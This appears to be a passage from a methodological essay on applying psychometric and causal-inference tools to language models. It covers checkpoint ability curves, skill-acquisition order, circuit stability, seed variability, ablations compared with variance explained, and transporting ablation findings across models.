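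Researchers who apply item response models to checkpoints usually assume that the items keep the same parameters. Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, estimated the difficulty and discrimination of benchmark questions from the answers of 102 language models. They then held these values fixed and used them to estimate the ability of 61 to 94 checkpoints from each of six other training runs. For each checkpoint, their method repeatedly chose the question with the most information about its ability:

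I(θ) = a² P(θ) [1 − P(θ)]

where a is the discrimination and P(θ) is the probability of a correct answer. A question with a discrimination of 1.5 and a difficulty of 0.5 has an information value of 0.56 for a checkpoint at θ = 0.5, but only 0.02 for one at θ = −2.5, which would almost certainly fail. Early checkpoints therefore got easy questions and later ones got harder questions.

The resulting learning curves were much smoother. With ten questions per benchmark, the rank correlation between a checkpoint's place in training and its measured performance was 0.76, compared with 0.48 for an earlier method that also used ten questions. This is useful for developers who want to monitor a run with few questions. But the method applies an order of difficulty estimated from 102 different language models to the growth of one, which again assumes local homogeneity. A smooth curve is weak evidence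 for that assumption, because many weighted averages of correct answers would rise during training. A better test would be to estimate the difficulties from the checkpoints of a single run and compare them with the original ones.

Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Scaling Laws*, worked on a larger scale, with 6,612 checkpoints and 37,682 questions from ten benchmarks. Instead of using only right and wrong answers, they also used the probability that each checkpoint gave to the correct option. They found that ability rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the computation used in training:

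θ_i ≈ a log(C_i) + b

where C_i is the amount of computation behind checkpoint i, and a and b differ between language models. If a tenfold increase in computation raises θ by 1, the probability of success on a question might rise from 0.18 to 0.50, and to 0.82 after another tenfold increase. After estimating the question parameters once, they needed only 50 questions per benchmark to get useful forecasts.

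The straight line makes it harder to tell one ability from several. If mathematics and reading depend on separate abilities, and each rises in a straight line with log(C), the two abilities will correlate perfectly within a run, so a single θ would predict both very well. Truong and colleagues wanted forecasts, and for that purpose it doesn't matter whether θ represents one ability or two that rise together.

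### The order in which skills appear

The development of different language models could look alike because of a general ability, but also because the models learn particular skills in a common order. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested for a common order with 91 short tasks. Of these, 53 were simple, such as turning "run" into "running", and 38 combined simple ones, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". They tested about 20 checkpoints from each of ten models, which came from several developers and had 410 million to 13 billion parameters.

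A skill counted as learned at the first checkpoint where the model's accuracy on it was above 80%. The language models learned the skills in a very similar order, with an average rank correlation of 0.81 over the 45 pairs of models (range 0.64 to 0.93). They learned copying first, then simple changes to words, then translation and other tasks that require knowledge. In 54 of 76 cases, they learned the combined task no earlier than its parts, and in three cases they learned it before both parts.

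The correlations dropped substantially when Liu and colleagues counted a skill as learned once a network reached some fraction of its own best score, instead of a fixed threshold. They reasonably argue that a weak network can reach a fraction of a poor score without having the skill. But the fixed threshold also tends to raise the correlations, because all the tasks that a network never learns tie for last place, and hard tasks tend to be hard for every network.

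The checkpoints were also far apart. A combined task and its parts could cross the threshold between the same two checkpoints, and Liu and colleagues would count this as the predicted order. In the smaller Pythia models, van der Wal and colleagues found that most learning took place between about 2 and 20 billion tokens. Many simple skills may therefore appear too close together to rank.

Liu and colleagues also tried to predict learning curves from the network's activations. They represented each task by the network's average activations when it answered correctly. To predict the curve of a combined task, they gave more weight to the curves of tasks with similar activations. The squared correlation between predicted and actual curves averaged 0.68 to 0.84, depending on the language model.

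These figures have the same trend problem as the mathematics and coding scores. Two rising curves correlate strongly even if one is far above the other. For the largest network, OLMo-2 13B, predicting from only the simple tasks barely changed the squared correlation (0.86, compared with 0.84 with all the tasks), but it raised the average error from 10 to 24 percentage points. The average errors with all the tasks, 7 to 20 points, are better evidence that similar activations go with similar development.

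Even if networks always learned one skill before another, that would not show that the first helps them learn the second. Children lose their milk teeth before they learn algebra, but losing teeth does not help them learn it. To test whether two skills reinforce each other, researchers would have to give a network extra training in one of them. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work by Mayee Chen and colleagues that defines dependence between skills by whether training on one reduces the data needed to learn the other.

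### The same procedure with different heads

A network's internal parts can change even when its performance doesn't. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) tracked the circuits for four simple tasks, including the sentences with two names, across checkpoints of Pythia networks with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. At each checkpoint, they searched for the smallest circuit that kept at least 80% of the network's performance.

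The finished network completes "Anna and Ben met before Anna gave the keys to" with "Ben" in three steps. One group of attention heads detects that "Anna" has occurred twice, and a second group passes this information on. Then "name-mover" heads attend to "Ben" and copy it, while other heads make "Anna" less probable.

The individual heads performing these functions changed during training. In the 160-million-parameter network, one head began to act as a name-mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at about 30 billion. Another head, which helped the network continue sequences such as "11, 12", lost this function late in training just as a head in a later layer acquired it. Performance on the tasks stayed about the same despite these changes.

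To test whether the procedure itself persisted, Tigges and colleagues compared two ablations for each of its steps. For example, if removing everything that feeds into the name-movers lowers the preference for "Ben" by 4 units, and removing only the second group of heads lowers it by 2.4, that group accounts for 60% of the effect. Once the circuit had formed, these percentages remained fairly stable in all the networks they tested, generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads in the third step.

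These results are good evidence that the main route to the answer persisted. They don't rule out other routes, because the known heads did not account for the whole effect. The four tasks were also simple enough for small networks, and all the networks came from one family trained on the same text. Tigges and colleagues warn that harder tasks could allow a wider variety of procedures.

An intervention on "the same head" may therefore not be the same intervention at two checkpoints. Zeroing the temporary name-mover at 20 billion tokens would probably reduce the network's preference for the right name, while zeroing it at 40 billion might do little. A researcher who followed only that head could conclude that the network had lost an ability it still had. It is safer to identify the heads again at each checkpoint by what they do.

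### When the average describes nobody

Most training runs with different seeds develop in similar ways. Van der Wal and colleagues found only two outliers among their 50 runs, both at the largest model size, and the average accuracy of the other runs was fairly consistent within each size. The outliers' prediction error spiked suddenly, and their parameter statistics became unusual well before their benchmark scores dropped. But predicting the final scores from these statistics required at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps, so the early signs were not yet a dependable warning.

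Zhao and colleagues found much larger differences between seeds on tasks that depend on a single rule. In one experiment, they trained small networks to turn statements into questions. For example, "The dog that can swim will bark" should become "Will the dog that can swim bark?", but a network that always moves the first auxiliary verb would produce "Can the dog that swim will bark?" Both rules fit the training questions but give different answers on the test, so a network scores 100% if it always uses the correct rule and 0% if it always uses the wrong one.

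Each setting had 80 networks trained with different seeds. When 90% of the relevant training sentences favoured the correct rule, most six-layer networks scored 100%, but some scored 0%. Three-layer networks clustered around 70%, apparently because they were too small to learn either rule properly.

They found a similar split for adding long numbers, using 200 seeds at each size. Average accuracy rose fairly smoothly as the networks became larger, because both the share of successful runs and the accuracy of those runs increased. If the unsuccessful runs score about zero, the average is

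mean score = π × mean score of successful runs

where π is the share of successful runs. If successful runs average 80% and their share grows from 0.3 to 0.6, the overall mean rises from 24% to 48%. A person who saw only the means would conclude that a typical network had become half competent, although no network scored anywhere near 48%.

On MMLU, the split remained when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous measure of error, so it did not come only from counting answers as right or wrong. The networks' error in predicting ordinary text, however, formed a single smooth cluster. Benchmarks that average over many kinds of questions may therefore hide splits in particular skills, which would help to explain why the PolyPythias runs looked so consistent.

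Zhao and colleagues varied the size of the networks and their training data, not the training time, but the same arithmetic applies to checkpoints. If ten runs each jump from 0% to 100% at a different checkpoint, their average will rise in ten small steps even though no run developed gradually. The analyst therefore has to examine each run before averaging. A latent variable with two categories, "has the rule" and "lacks it", may also describe such networks better than a continuous θ.

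### Changing development

Checkpoints can show that an internal pattern appears before an ability, but something else could cause both and produce the pattern first. To test whether the pattern causes the ability, a researcher has to intervene in training.

In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) repeatedly measured BERT, a language model that learns by filling in hidden words, as it trained. Some of BERT's attention heads come to link grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object. This syntactic attention pattern appeared abruptly at around 20,000 steps in all three of their ordinary runs. Soon afterwards, the networks improved sharply on BLiMP, which tests whether a language model prefers "These patients do respect themselves" to "These patients do respect himself".

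Chen and colleagues then added a term to the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce:

L = L_words + λ Σ γ(x_i, x_j)

L_words is the ordinary error in guessing hidden words. γ (gamma) measures the strongest attention that any head gives to a pair of grammatically related words, and the sum includes all such pairs in the text. Here λ is the weight of the new term, not a factor loading. A positive λ penalizes the pattern, and a negative λ rewards it. The table shows averages over three seeds per setting after 100,000 steps. GLUE is a collection of language understanding tasks.

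| Training | Error on hidden words | BLiMP | GLUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Pattern suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Pattern promoted throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| Pattern suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

Suppressing the pattern lowered the grammar score by 7 points. This drop is unlikely to be entirely due to the extra term making BERT worse at everything, because promoting the pattern damaged the other two measures even more and left the grammar score unchanged. The timing also supports a connection between the pattern and grammar. When Chen and colleagues delayed the pattern by suppressing it early in training, the improvement in grammar still came after the pattern appeared.

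The experiment supports the claim that suppressing this kind of attention during training makes BERT's grammar worse. Chen and colleagues' conclusion that the pattern is necessary for grammatical abilities to develop is too strong for these results. Guessing would give 0.50 on BLiMP, so the suppressed networks kept 0.17 of the ordinary networks' 0.24 advantage over guessing, or about 70%. The 7-point difference is only about twice its standard error. The penalty may also have affected more than the intended pattern, and Chen and colleagues accept that the real cause could be a closely associated structure.

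The effect also depended on when the suppression ended. Stopping after 3,000 steps slightly improved the network's predictions at 100,000 steps, but this advantage was no longer significant at 300,000. After much longer suppression, the pattern never rose abruptly. Results were worst when the suppression ended at about 6,000 steps, just as the networks were acquiring a different strategy that seemed to rely more on distant words.

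Suppressing a part during training shows how well the network performs if it never develops that part. Ablating the part in the finished network instead measures performance without something the network developed with. Chen and colleagues point out that a useless part could become so entangled with others that removing it harms performance. A network that had developed without the part might perform just as well. A part could also be useful during training but unnecessary afterwards.

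Chen and colleagues also compared 25 fully trained BERT networks that differed only in their random seeds. The strength of the syntactic pattern did not correlate with the networks' grammar scores, so this comparison alone would have missed the influence that the training experiment revealed. One explanation is that all 25 networks had enough of the pattern that differences in its strength didn't affect their scores, even though removing it from any one of them would lower that network's score.

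More recent research suggests that the experiment's main weakness is its small number of seeds. If networks either succeed or fail at a task and three quarters of seeds succeed, three runs will include at least two failures about 16% of the time, so comparing three runs with three others could easily mislead. BLiMP is less vulnerable because it averages over 67 kinds of grammatical contrast, but a result for any one contrast would need many more runs.

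Zhao and colleagues' experiment on questions used 80 seeds per setting and also intervened on training by varying the share of sentences that favoured the correct rule. Increasing this share to 10% raised the average score from near 0% to about 80%, mainly because more networks learned the rule. But changing the text could affect many internal patterns at once, so we cannot tell from this experiment which of them was responsible. Van der Wal and colleagues suggest that interventions may also be needed to establish how circuits and phases of training are connected, and leave these to future work. Chen and colleagues' penalty is a targeted intervention, and applying it to 80 seeds would provide enough runs to show whether it weakens grammar a little in every network or prevents some networks from learning particular rules at all.

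## Linking internal causes to score differences between models

Suppressing syntactic attention in BERT lowered its grammar scores, but differences in that attention did not explain why some of 25 fully trained BERT networks scored higher than others. These findings are compatible because a part can matter inside each language model without contributing much to the differences between models.

### A large effect and a small share of the variance

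Suppose that every language model contains a mechanism M for working through calculations, and that benchmark scores follow the equation

score_i = 40 + 20 M_i + u_i

M_i is the strength of the mechanism in language model i, with an average of 1, and u_i is the combined effect of all other causes, with an average of 0. Removing the mechanism (setting M to 0) lowers every language model's score by about 20 points, so the average score falls from 60 to 40.

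Now suppose that M has a standard deviation of only 0.05 across language models, while the scores have one of 12. The share of the variance that M accounts for is

20² × 0.05² / 12² = 1 / 144 ≈ 0.7%

If M had a standard deviation of 0.3 instead, its share would be 36 / 144 = 25%, but removing it would lower the score by no more than before. The ablation measures the 20 in the equation, not the spread of M.

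This calculation assumes that M is independent of the other causes, but larger networks might have a slightly stronger M and also be better at everything else. Suppose that M has a correlation of 0.8 with u and still has a standard deviation of 0.05. M then contributes a standard deviation of 1 point, and the other causes must contribute about 11.2, because 1² + 11.2² + 2 × 0.8 × 1 × 11.2 ≈ 144. The correlation between M and the score is (1 + 0.8 × 11.2) / 12 ≈ 0.83, so M would predict 69% of the variance. A researcher who only observed finished language models could mistake M, a minor contributor, for the main reason their scores differ.

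*The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) reports tests on 21 language models in which disabling as few as three neurons could ruin performance. In a model with 72 billion parameters and over 1.1 billion neurons, disabling three raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by up to 20 orders of magnitude. But every model on a leaderboard presumably has its critical neurons intact, so their presence can't explain why one scores 70% and another 50%.

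The collapse was abrupt, which is another reason not to infer differences between language models from a complete removal. If scores rose by 20 points as M went from 0 to 0.5 and then stopped rising, differences in M would cause none of the score differences between language models with an M between 0.9 and 1.1.

### A strong factor without a shared part

The reverse can happen too. Imagine that language models have three separate mechanisms, for mathematics, coding and general knowledge, and that each affects only its own benchmark. All three get stronger with more training. If s_i is the amount of training, standardized across language models, the scores might be

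- mathematics = 0.9 s_i + e_i1
- coding = 0.8 s_i + e_i2
- general knowledge = 0.6 s_i + e_i3

This is the one-factor formula with s in place of θ, so the benchmarks correlate at 0.72, 0.54 and 0.48, and a single factor fits perfectly. The factor has a causal interpretation, since more training raises all three scores. But this common cause is outside the neural network, and a researcher who searched inside for a part that affects all three benchmarks would not find one. A network of skills that reinforce each other, like the one Epskamp and colleagues analysed, could also produce a factor without such a part.

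There is some evidence that different abilities are separate within large language models. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) studied six language models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. They used 46 tasks in four domains that rely on different networks in the human brain: language, formal reasoning (mathematics, logic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. For each task, they estimated which 0.1% of neurons mattered most, replaced those neurons' activations, and measured accuracy on each of the other 45 tasks.

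| Neurons from | Average drop on other tasks in the same domain (points) | Average drop on tasks in other domains (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | under 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

The pattern was similar in all six language models. The tasks' vocabulary probably doesn't fully explain it, because GPT-2, which handles many of the same words but can't do the reasoning, showed only the division between language and everything else.

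However, the method could easily have missed a general capacity. Each task consisted of pairs of problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16, and a neuron's estimated importance depended on how much its activation differed between the two. A neuron that is equally active on both problems gets an importance of zero, even if the model needs it to solve them. The study is therefore good evidence that separate neurons carry the details of different kinds of problems, but weak evidence against a general capacity. Han and colleagues also didn't relate the ablations to score differences between models, and their six language models would have been too few for a factor analysis.

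### Four combinations

A part can also matter little in both respects. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compares two kinds of heads in 12 language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Researchers had proposed each kind as the basis of in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. A function vector head carries a compact representation of the task, such as "give the opposite of this word".

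Removing function vector heads lowered accuracy substantially in all 12 language models. Removing induction heads also seemed to lower accuracy somewhat, but some of them acted as function vector heads too. When Yin and Steinhardt kept those heads, removing the other induction heads from models with over a billion parameters lowered accuracy about as little as removing random heads. The average strength of induction heads was fairly similar across the 12 models.

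| Effect within a language model | Contribution to differences between them | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Large | Large | The rule for forming questions in Zhao and colleagues' small networks, which scored 100% with the correct rule and 0% with the wrong one |
| Large | Small | The few neurons whose loss ruins a language model |
| No single part affects all scores | Large | The factor that reflects the amount of training in the example of three mechanisms |
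| Small | Small | Induction heads that do not also act as function vector heads |

The first row is the closest to a locally homogeneous construct like height. But local homogeneity requires more than a large effect in both columns. A change within one language model must also affect each score in the same proportions as a difference between two models does. The third row could include locally heterogeneous constructs, if the separate mechanisms behind the factor vary from one language model to the next. It could also include locally irrelevant constructs, such as the amount of training, which differs between finished language models but is constant within each.

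None of the three construct types matches the second row, since they all start from a latent variable on which people differ. A part that every examinee has to the same degree produces no differences in their scores, so a factor analysis across examinees can't detect it, even if each examinee depends on it heavily.

### Effects in proportion to the loadings

A researcher who finds a part of a model that affects several benchmarks still has to decide whether it could be the factor. In *A statistical test to reject the structural interpretation*, VanderWeele and Vansteelandt (2020) derive a condition that the part would have to meet. They call a factor model "structural" if outside causes affect the items only through the latent variable and the items have no effects on anything else.

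Suppose that Z = 1 for examinees who received some treatment and Z = 0 for the others. If the treatment affects the scores only through θ, then for every benchmark j

E(X_j | Z = 1) − E(X_j | Z = 0) = λ_j [E(θ | Z = 1) − E(θ | Z = 0)]

The expression in square brackets is the treatment's effect on θ, which is the same for every benchmark, so dividing each benchmark's change by its loading must give the same result. Checking this does not require observing θ.

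The condition applies to any variable that is independent of the scores once θ is held constant, so Z need not be a treatment. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt applied it to a popular questionnaire on life satisfaction, whose five statements seem to share a single factor. People who agreed more strongly with any of the first four were 15% to 28% less likely to die within four years. Agreement with the fifth, "If I could live my life over, I would change almost nothing", was almost unrelated to mortality. With data from 12,135 people, the test rejected the structural interpretation (p ≈ 10⁻¹¹). VanderWeele and Vansteelandt still consider the questionnaire a useful summary, but different aspects of satisfaction seem to relate differently to mortality.

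Nobody seems to have applied the test to ablations in language models, so its use here is a proposal. The table shows two imaginary ablations, with each drop in score measured in standard deviations of that benchmark's scores across language models. For example, if mathematics scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, a loss of 9 points is a drop of 0.45 standard deviations.

| Benchmark | Loading | Drop, ablation A | Drop ÷ loading | Drop, ablation B | Drop ÷ loading |
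|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Coding | 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| General knowledge | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

Ablation A passes because lowering θ by half a unit would produce exactly these drops. Ablation B fails because it hardly affects coding, which has the second-highest loading.

The test assumes that the one-factor equation holds, with accurate loadings and a linear relation between θ and each score. If a language model is reduced to guessing on one benchmark, its score can't fall any further, which would distort the ratios. Applying the equation to an ablation in a single language model also requires local homogeneity, because the equation describes population averages and its loadings come from differences between language models. Ablating the corresponding part in many language models and averaging the drops in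 score would avoid this requirement.

VanderWeele and Vansteelandt also offer a version of the test that doesn't use estimated loadings. It requires at least three values of Z, such as no ablation and two different ablations, and tests whether the effects of the two ablations have the same ratios across benchmarks. The two ablations would have to target different parts of the model. If effects are proportional to the strength of the ablation, half an ablation of the mathematics heads has half the effect of a full one on every benchmark, so the pair would pass the test even if those heads affected only mathematics.

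### Passing and failing

An ablation can produce the predicted drops in scores for the wrong reasons. The loadings in the analysis of 156 language models ranged only from 0.768 to 0.943, so the predicted drops for its ten benchmarks are nearly equal. Any general damage that lowered all ten scores by similar amounts would come close to matching them. In Li and Subramani's study, zeroing circuits that consisted largely of MLP blocks hurt different tasks about equally, but this does not show that the MLP blocks are a general intelligence.

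Measurement error makes this worse. If each drop has a standard error of 0.1, the results of ablation A (0.45, 0.40 and 0.30) are statistically indistinguishable from three equal drops of 0.38. A stricter test would include benchmarks with low loadings, because an ablation that acts through θ should barely affect them. Raven's matrices would be a good candidate because scores on them were almost unrelated to scores on standard benchmarks.

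In the example of three separate mechanisms, if the "treatment" is less training, all three scores fall in proportion to their loadings. The structural interpretation then passes the test, although no part of the network affects all three scores. Passing therefore can't show where a common cause is located. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt say that passing is not proof, though they would count it as evidence if tests with many different treatments and outcomes all failed to reject the structural interpretation.

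In its strict form, the structural interpretation is almost certainly false for any benchmark, because a developer can raise one score alone by training on the leaked answers. A test realist needs only the weaker claim that some internal change would act on all the scores through a general ability, even if other changes affected only one. The failure of ablation B then shows only that the part it removes is not the general ability. But anyone free to try thousands of ablations will probably find one that passes by luck, so a successful ablation should also have to pass on benchmarks not used in the search.

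By this standard, none of the four groups of neurons in Han and colleagues' study looks like a general factor. The language neurons affected language tasks about 44 times as much as other tasks. For a general factor with loadings between 0.6 and 0.9, the largest drop should be only 1.5 times the smallest. Converting accuracy into standard deviations is unlikely to close the gap between 44 and 1.5.

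Kim, Shim and colleagues (2025) may have published the most suitable data for the test in *Benchmark Profiling*. They studied three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. With the help of another language model, they wrote 2,000 questions for each of ten abilities, such as deduction and recall of facts. For each ability, they zeroed the 1.024% of MLP parameters that seemed most important to it and tested the damaged model on ten benchmarks. Their impact score is the drop in accuracy divided by the model's original advantage over guessing. For example, if a model falls from 70% to 52% on four-option questions, the impact is (70 − 52) / (70 − 25) = 0.4.

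Most benchmarks depended on several abilities. In Llama 3.1 8B, the school mathematics benchmark GSM8K depended most on the parameters for recalling facts and for understanding relationships in a text, and only moderately on those for quantitative reasoning. GSM8K may actually draw on these abilities in this way, or the parameters may not have isolated the abilities they were named after. Some ablations improved scores. If all loadings are positive, an ablation that clearly raises one score and lowers another fails the proportionality test, whatever the exact loadings are. Kim, Shim and colleagues did not run the full test, which requires converting the score drops into standard deviations and combining them with loadings from a large sample of language models.

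### The same measure within and between examinees

Comparing an effect within language models to differences between them makes sense only if the scores measure the same thing in both cases. Adolf, Schuurman and colleagues (2014), in *Measurement invariance within and between individuals*, express this condition with a factor model that has indices for both the person i and the time t:

y_it = τ_it + Λ_it η_it + ε_it

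Here y contains the observed scores, η (eta) the latent variables, τ (tau) the intercepts, Λ (capital lambda) the factor loadings and ε the residuals. In the most general case, all of these can differ between people and change over time. Measurement invariance, which Borsboom and Dolan also required, holds if τ, Λ and the residual variances are the same for everyone at all times.

Even when measurement invariance holds, the latent variables can behave differently in different people. Adolf and colleagues therefore distinguish it from ergodicity, which also requires the latent variables to follow the same process in everyone. They regard local homogeneity as essentially the same condition as measurement invariance over people and time. Local homogeneity is therefore a more realistic goal than ergodicity for language models, which differ in how fast they learn and how much they know.

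To show how researchers can test the condition, Adolf and colleagues reanalysed daily ratings from three students, who had described themselves on 90 consecutive days with adjectives such as "sociable" and "helpful". For each pair of students, the best statistical model had equal loadings but different intercepts. Extraversion and agreeableness seemed to affect the ratings in the same way within each student, but two students with the same level of a trait could still give different ratings. The reanalysis can't show how common this pattern is, because it covered only three students, whose data were conveniently regular.

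Language models could easily have different intercepts. Suppose that two models each gain 10 points on a benchmark for each unit of ability, but one has an intercept of 50 and the other has an intercept of 42 because it often answers in the wrong format. An intervention that raises ability by one unit adds 10 points in both. If their abilities are equal, their scores still differ by 8 points, and a researcher who assumed equal intercepts would wrongly conclude that one model is 0.8 units less able. Equal effects within models are therefore not enough to explain a difference in scores between them.

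The measure of an internal mechanism must also be comparable across models. Yin and Steinhardt measured the strength of a function vector head by giving the model examples with shuffled answers, inserting the head's usual activation for the task, and recording how much more probable the right answer became. The strongest heads were in two Pythia models with 1 and 1.4 billion parameters, while Llama 2, one of the largest models in the study, had very weak ones. Yin and Steinhardt suggest this may be because the two Pythia models have unusually large heads for their size. If so, a model that spreads the same work over many small heads would score low on each head without being worse at the task. The choice of questions could also affect the measure, since Rai and colleagues found that even variants of one task can depend on different circuits.

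### The study that would connect them

No study seems to have measured an internal mechanism in many comparable language models, intervened on it in each and used the results to explain their differences in scores, though several have done part of this. Yin and Steinhardt measured and removed induction heads and function vector heads in 12 language models. Removing function vector heads did more harm, relative to removing induction heads, in larger models, but the measured strength of function vector heads did not increase with model size. The measured strength of a mechanism may therefore be a poor guide to how much a model depends on it. Yin and Steinhardt didn't test whether this strength explained differences in accuracy between models of the same size.

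In *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models*, Chakraborty, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) related internal measures to scores but did not intervene. In eight language models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, they measured the uncertainty of next-token predictions and how widely activations varied. Each of their three measures correlated negatively with each of three benchmarks, at −0.32 to −0.75, but only one of the nine correlations was statistically significant. Uncertainty also correlated at −0.85 with the logarithm of model size. A benchmark that correlated at 0.85 with log size would therefore correlate at about −0.85 × 0.85 = −0.72 with uncertainty, even if uncertainty had no effect on the scores.

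*Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (Sabry and Belz, 2025) is the closest study to the one required. Sabry and Belz trained language models of three sizes with four recipes, using the same amount of computation for each recipe at a given size. One recipe used only natural text. The other three also included random sequences of 20 tokens, each repeated forwards, backwards, or in a randomly chosen direction, depending on the recipe, to encourage copying. They then measured the induction heads and removed the strongest 2% in each layer. The table shows the relative change in accuracy on 19 simple tasks that the models had to learn from examples in the prompt.

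| Training recipe | 0.5 billion parameters, induction heads removed | Random heads removed | 1 billion parameters, induction heads removed | Random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural text only | −14.6% | −4.2% | −19.5% | −4.0% |
| With forward copies | −10.3% | +3.8% | −14.5% | −2.6% |
| With backward copies | −8.3% | −1.2% | −12.9% | +0.7% |
| With both | −12.5% | 0.0% | −8.7% | −4.0% |

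Removing induction heads did more harm than removing random heads in every case. But at 0.5 billion parameters, intact networks trained with the four recipes had similar accuracy on these tasks, even though those trained with copies developed induction heads about two layers earlier. This resembles the second of the four combinations, in which there is a clear effect within each network but little difference between networks.

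At 1 billion parameters, the networks trained only on natural text were clearly the most accurate and also lost the most accuracy without their induction heads. The other networks were trained with copied sequences in place of some natural text, and they were worse at predicting ordinary text (a perplexity of 14.9, compared with 14.1). That alone could explain the difference in accuracy, so the result does not show that greater reliance on induction heads made the networks better. The recipes also failed to control the mechanism as intended, since at this size the networks trained on natural text had more heads that showed copying than the networks trained with forward copies (12 compared with 6).

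A full study could proceed as follows:

1. Train many language models with the same architecture, size and amount of computation, and vary their seeds and training text.
2. Measure the strength of a mechanism M in each of them with the same procedure, and check that the benchmarks meet the conditions for measurement invariance.
3. Raise and lower M slightly in each one, within the range that occurs naturally, and record the change in every score.
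4. Compare these changes with the differences in score between language models that naturally have more or less of M.
5. Set M to the same level in all of them and measure how much of the variance in scores disappears.

The fourth step can reveal confounding. In the opening example, raising M by 0.1 inside any language model adds 2 points. If M is independent of the other causes, two models that differ by 0.1 in M will differ by 2 points on average. But if M correlates at 0.8 with the other causes, they will differ by about 20 points, ten times the effect of the intervention.

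The fifth step measures M's contribution directly. If M is independent of the other causes, giving every language model the same M reduces the variance from 144 to 143, the 0.7% from the original calculation. With the correlation of 0.8, the variance falls to about 125, a reduction of 13%, because equalizing M also removes the variance that came from M and the other causes being high or low together. This is still far less than the 69% that M would appear to explain if the researcher only observed it.

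Keeping size fixed removes the most obvious confounder, but it also excludes any contribution M makes to the advantage of larger networks. Researchers could repeat the study at several sizes and test whether equalizing M also reduces the score differences between sizes.

The number of language models required depends on M's share of the variance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 25% share at the usual significance level, researchers need about 30 independently trained language models. For a 0.7% share, they need about 1,100. PolyPythias provides only ten runs at each size, so researchers can reliably detect a mechanism only if it accounts for about 60% of the variance or more. Most of those runs also had similar scores, which leaves little variation to explain. Varying the training text would create larger differences in scores, but it would also change many mechanisms at once, making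 the interventions in each language model even more necessary.

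## Applying a causal finding from one language model to others

Bair and colleagues zeroed five of Llama 3.1 8B's attention heads, which lowered its school mathematics score by about 40 points. This result concerns one set of parameters. Anyone applying it to other models has to choose which ones, and they differ in how much they share with Llama 3.1 8B.

| Target | What usually stays the same | What may differ |
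|---|---|---|
| Another seed | Architecture, size, training text | Starting values, order of the text |
| Another size | Training text, general design | Number and width of layers, number of heads |
| Another family | The basic Transformer design | Nearly everything else |
| A later version | The earlier parameters, if the developer continued training | Whatever the further training changed |

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, assume that changing a model's random seed makes less difference than changing its size or family. If so, the agreement between seeds gives a rough upper limit on how well a finding will carry over to a new size or family. A later version of a model can be closer to the original than a model trained from a new seed, or much further away. In Li and Subramani's study, one circuit lost most of its importance during a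 short final stage of training.

### When an effect carries over

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, study this problem for any two populations where researchers have run an experiment in one and can only observe the other. They remark that the literature mostly lists threats to generalization, perhaps because listing threats seems more prudent than stating assumptions that others can criticize. They instead work out which assumptions would let researchers transport an effect from the first population to the second.

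In their main example, a randomized trial in Los Angeles measures the effect of a treatment x on an outcome y at every age z. New Yorkers are older on average. If people of the same age respond in the same way in both cities, the outcome of giving everyone in New York the treatment is

P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P*(z)

where the star marks the target population. The formula takes the result for each age from the Los Angeles trial and weights it by the share of New Yorkers of that age.

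Pearl and Bareinboim represent the assumptions in a selection diagram, which is an ordinary causal diagram, with an arrow from each cause to its effect, plus a node S pointing at every variable whose mechanism might differ between the populations. In the example, S points at age. It doesn't point at the outcome, because the formula is valid only if the outcome's mechanism is assumed to be the same in both cities. If S pointed at every variable, the researchers would have no reason to think that the two cities shared any mechanism, and they couldn't use the trial to draw conclusions about New York.

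Suppose that ablating some heads lowers a language model's score by 30 percentage points on long items and by 5 on short ones. Each drop is the difference between the scores with and without the ablation, so we can apply the formula to both scores and subtract one result from the other.

- benchmark with 50% long items: 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 5 = 17.5 points
- target with 20% long items: 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 5 = 10 points

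The 10-point figure is correct only if the ablation also lowers scores in the target by 30 points on long items and 5 on short ones. This might not hold even for the same network if length is a stand-in for something else, as language proficiency is for age in Pearl and Bareinboim's version of this problem. Suppose the ablation really affects items with several steps, and that in the original benchmark all the long items had several steps and the short ones had one. If half of the target's long items are merely wordy, the average drop on long items is only 17.5 points, and the total drop is 0.2 × 17.5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7.5 points.

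An ablation may make a network's answers longer, though it cannot change the length of the questions. An analyst who groups items by answer length therefore has to replace the weights P*(z) with P*(z | do(x)), the distribution of answer lengths in the target after the ablation. The target's accuracy must also be high enough to fall by the predicted amount, since a network that gets 20% of long items right cannot lose 30 points on them.

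Applying the finding to a different language model is harder. If both models take the same benchmark, the share of long items is the same and the formula returns 17.5. Reweighting corrects for a different mix of items, but not for a different network. The network is the mechanism that turns a question into an answer, so replacing it puts an S directly on the outcome.

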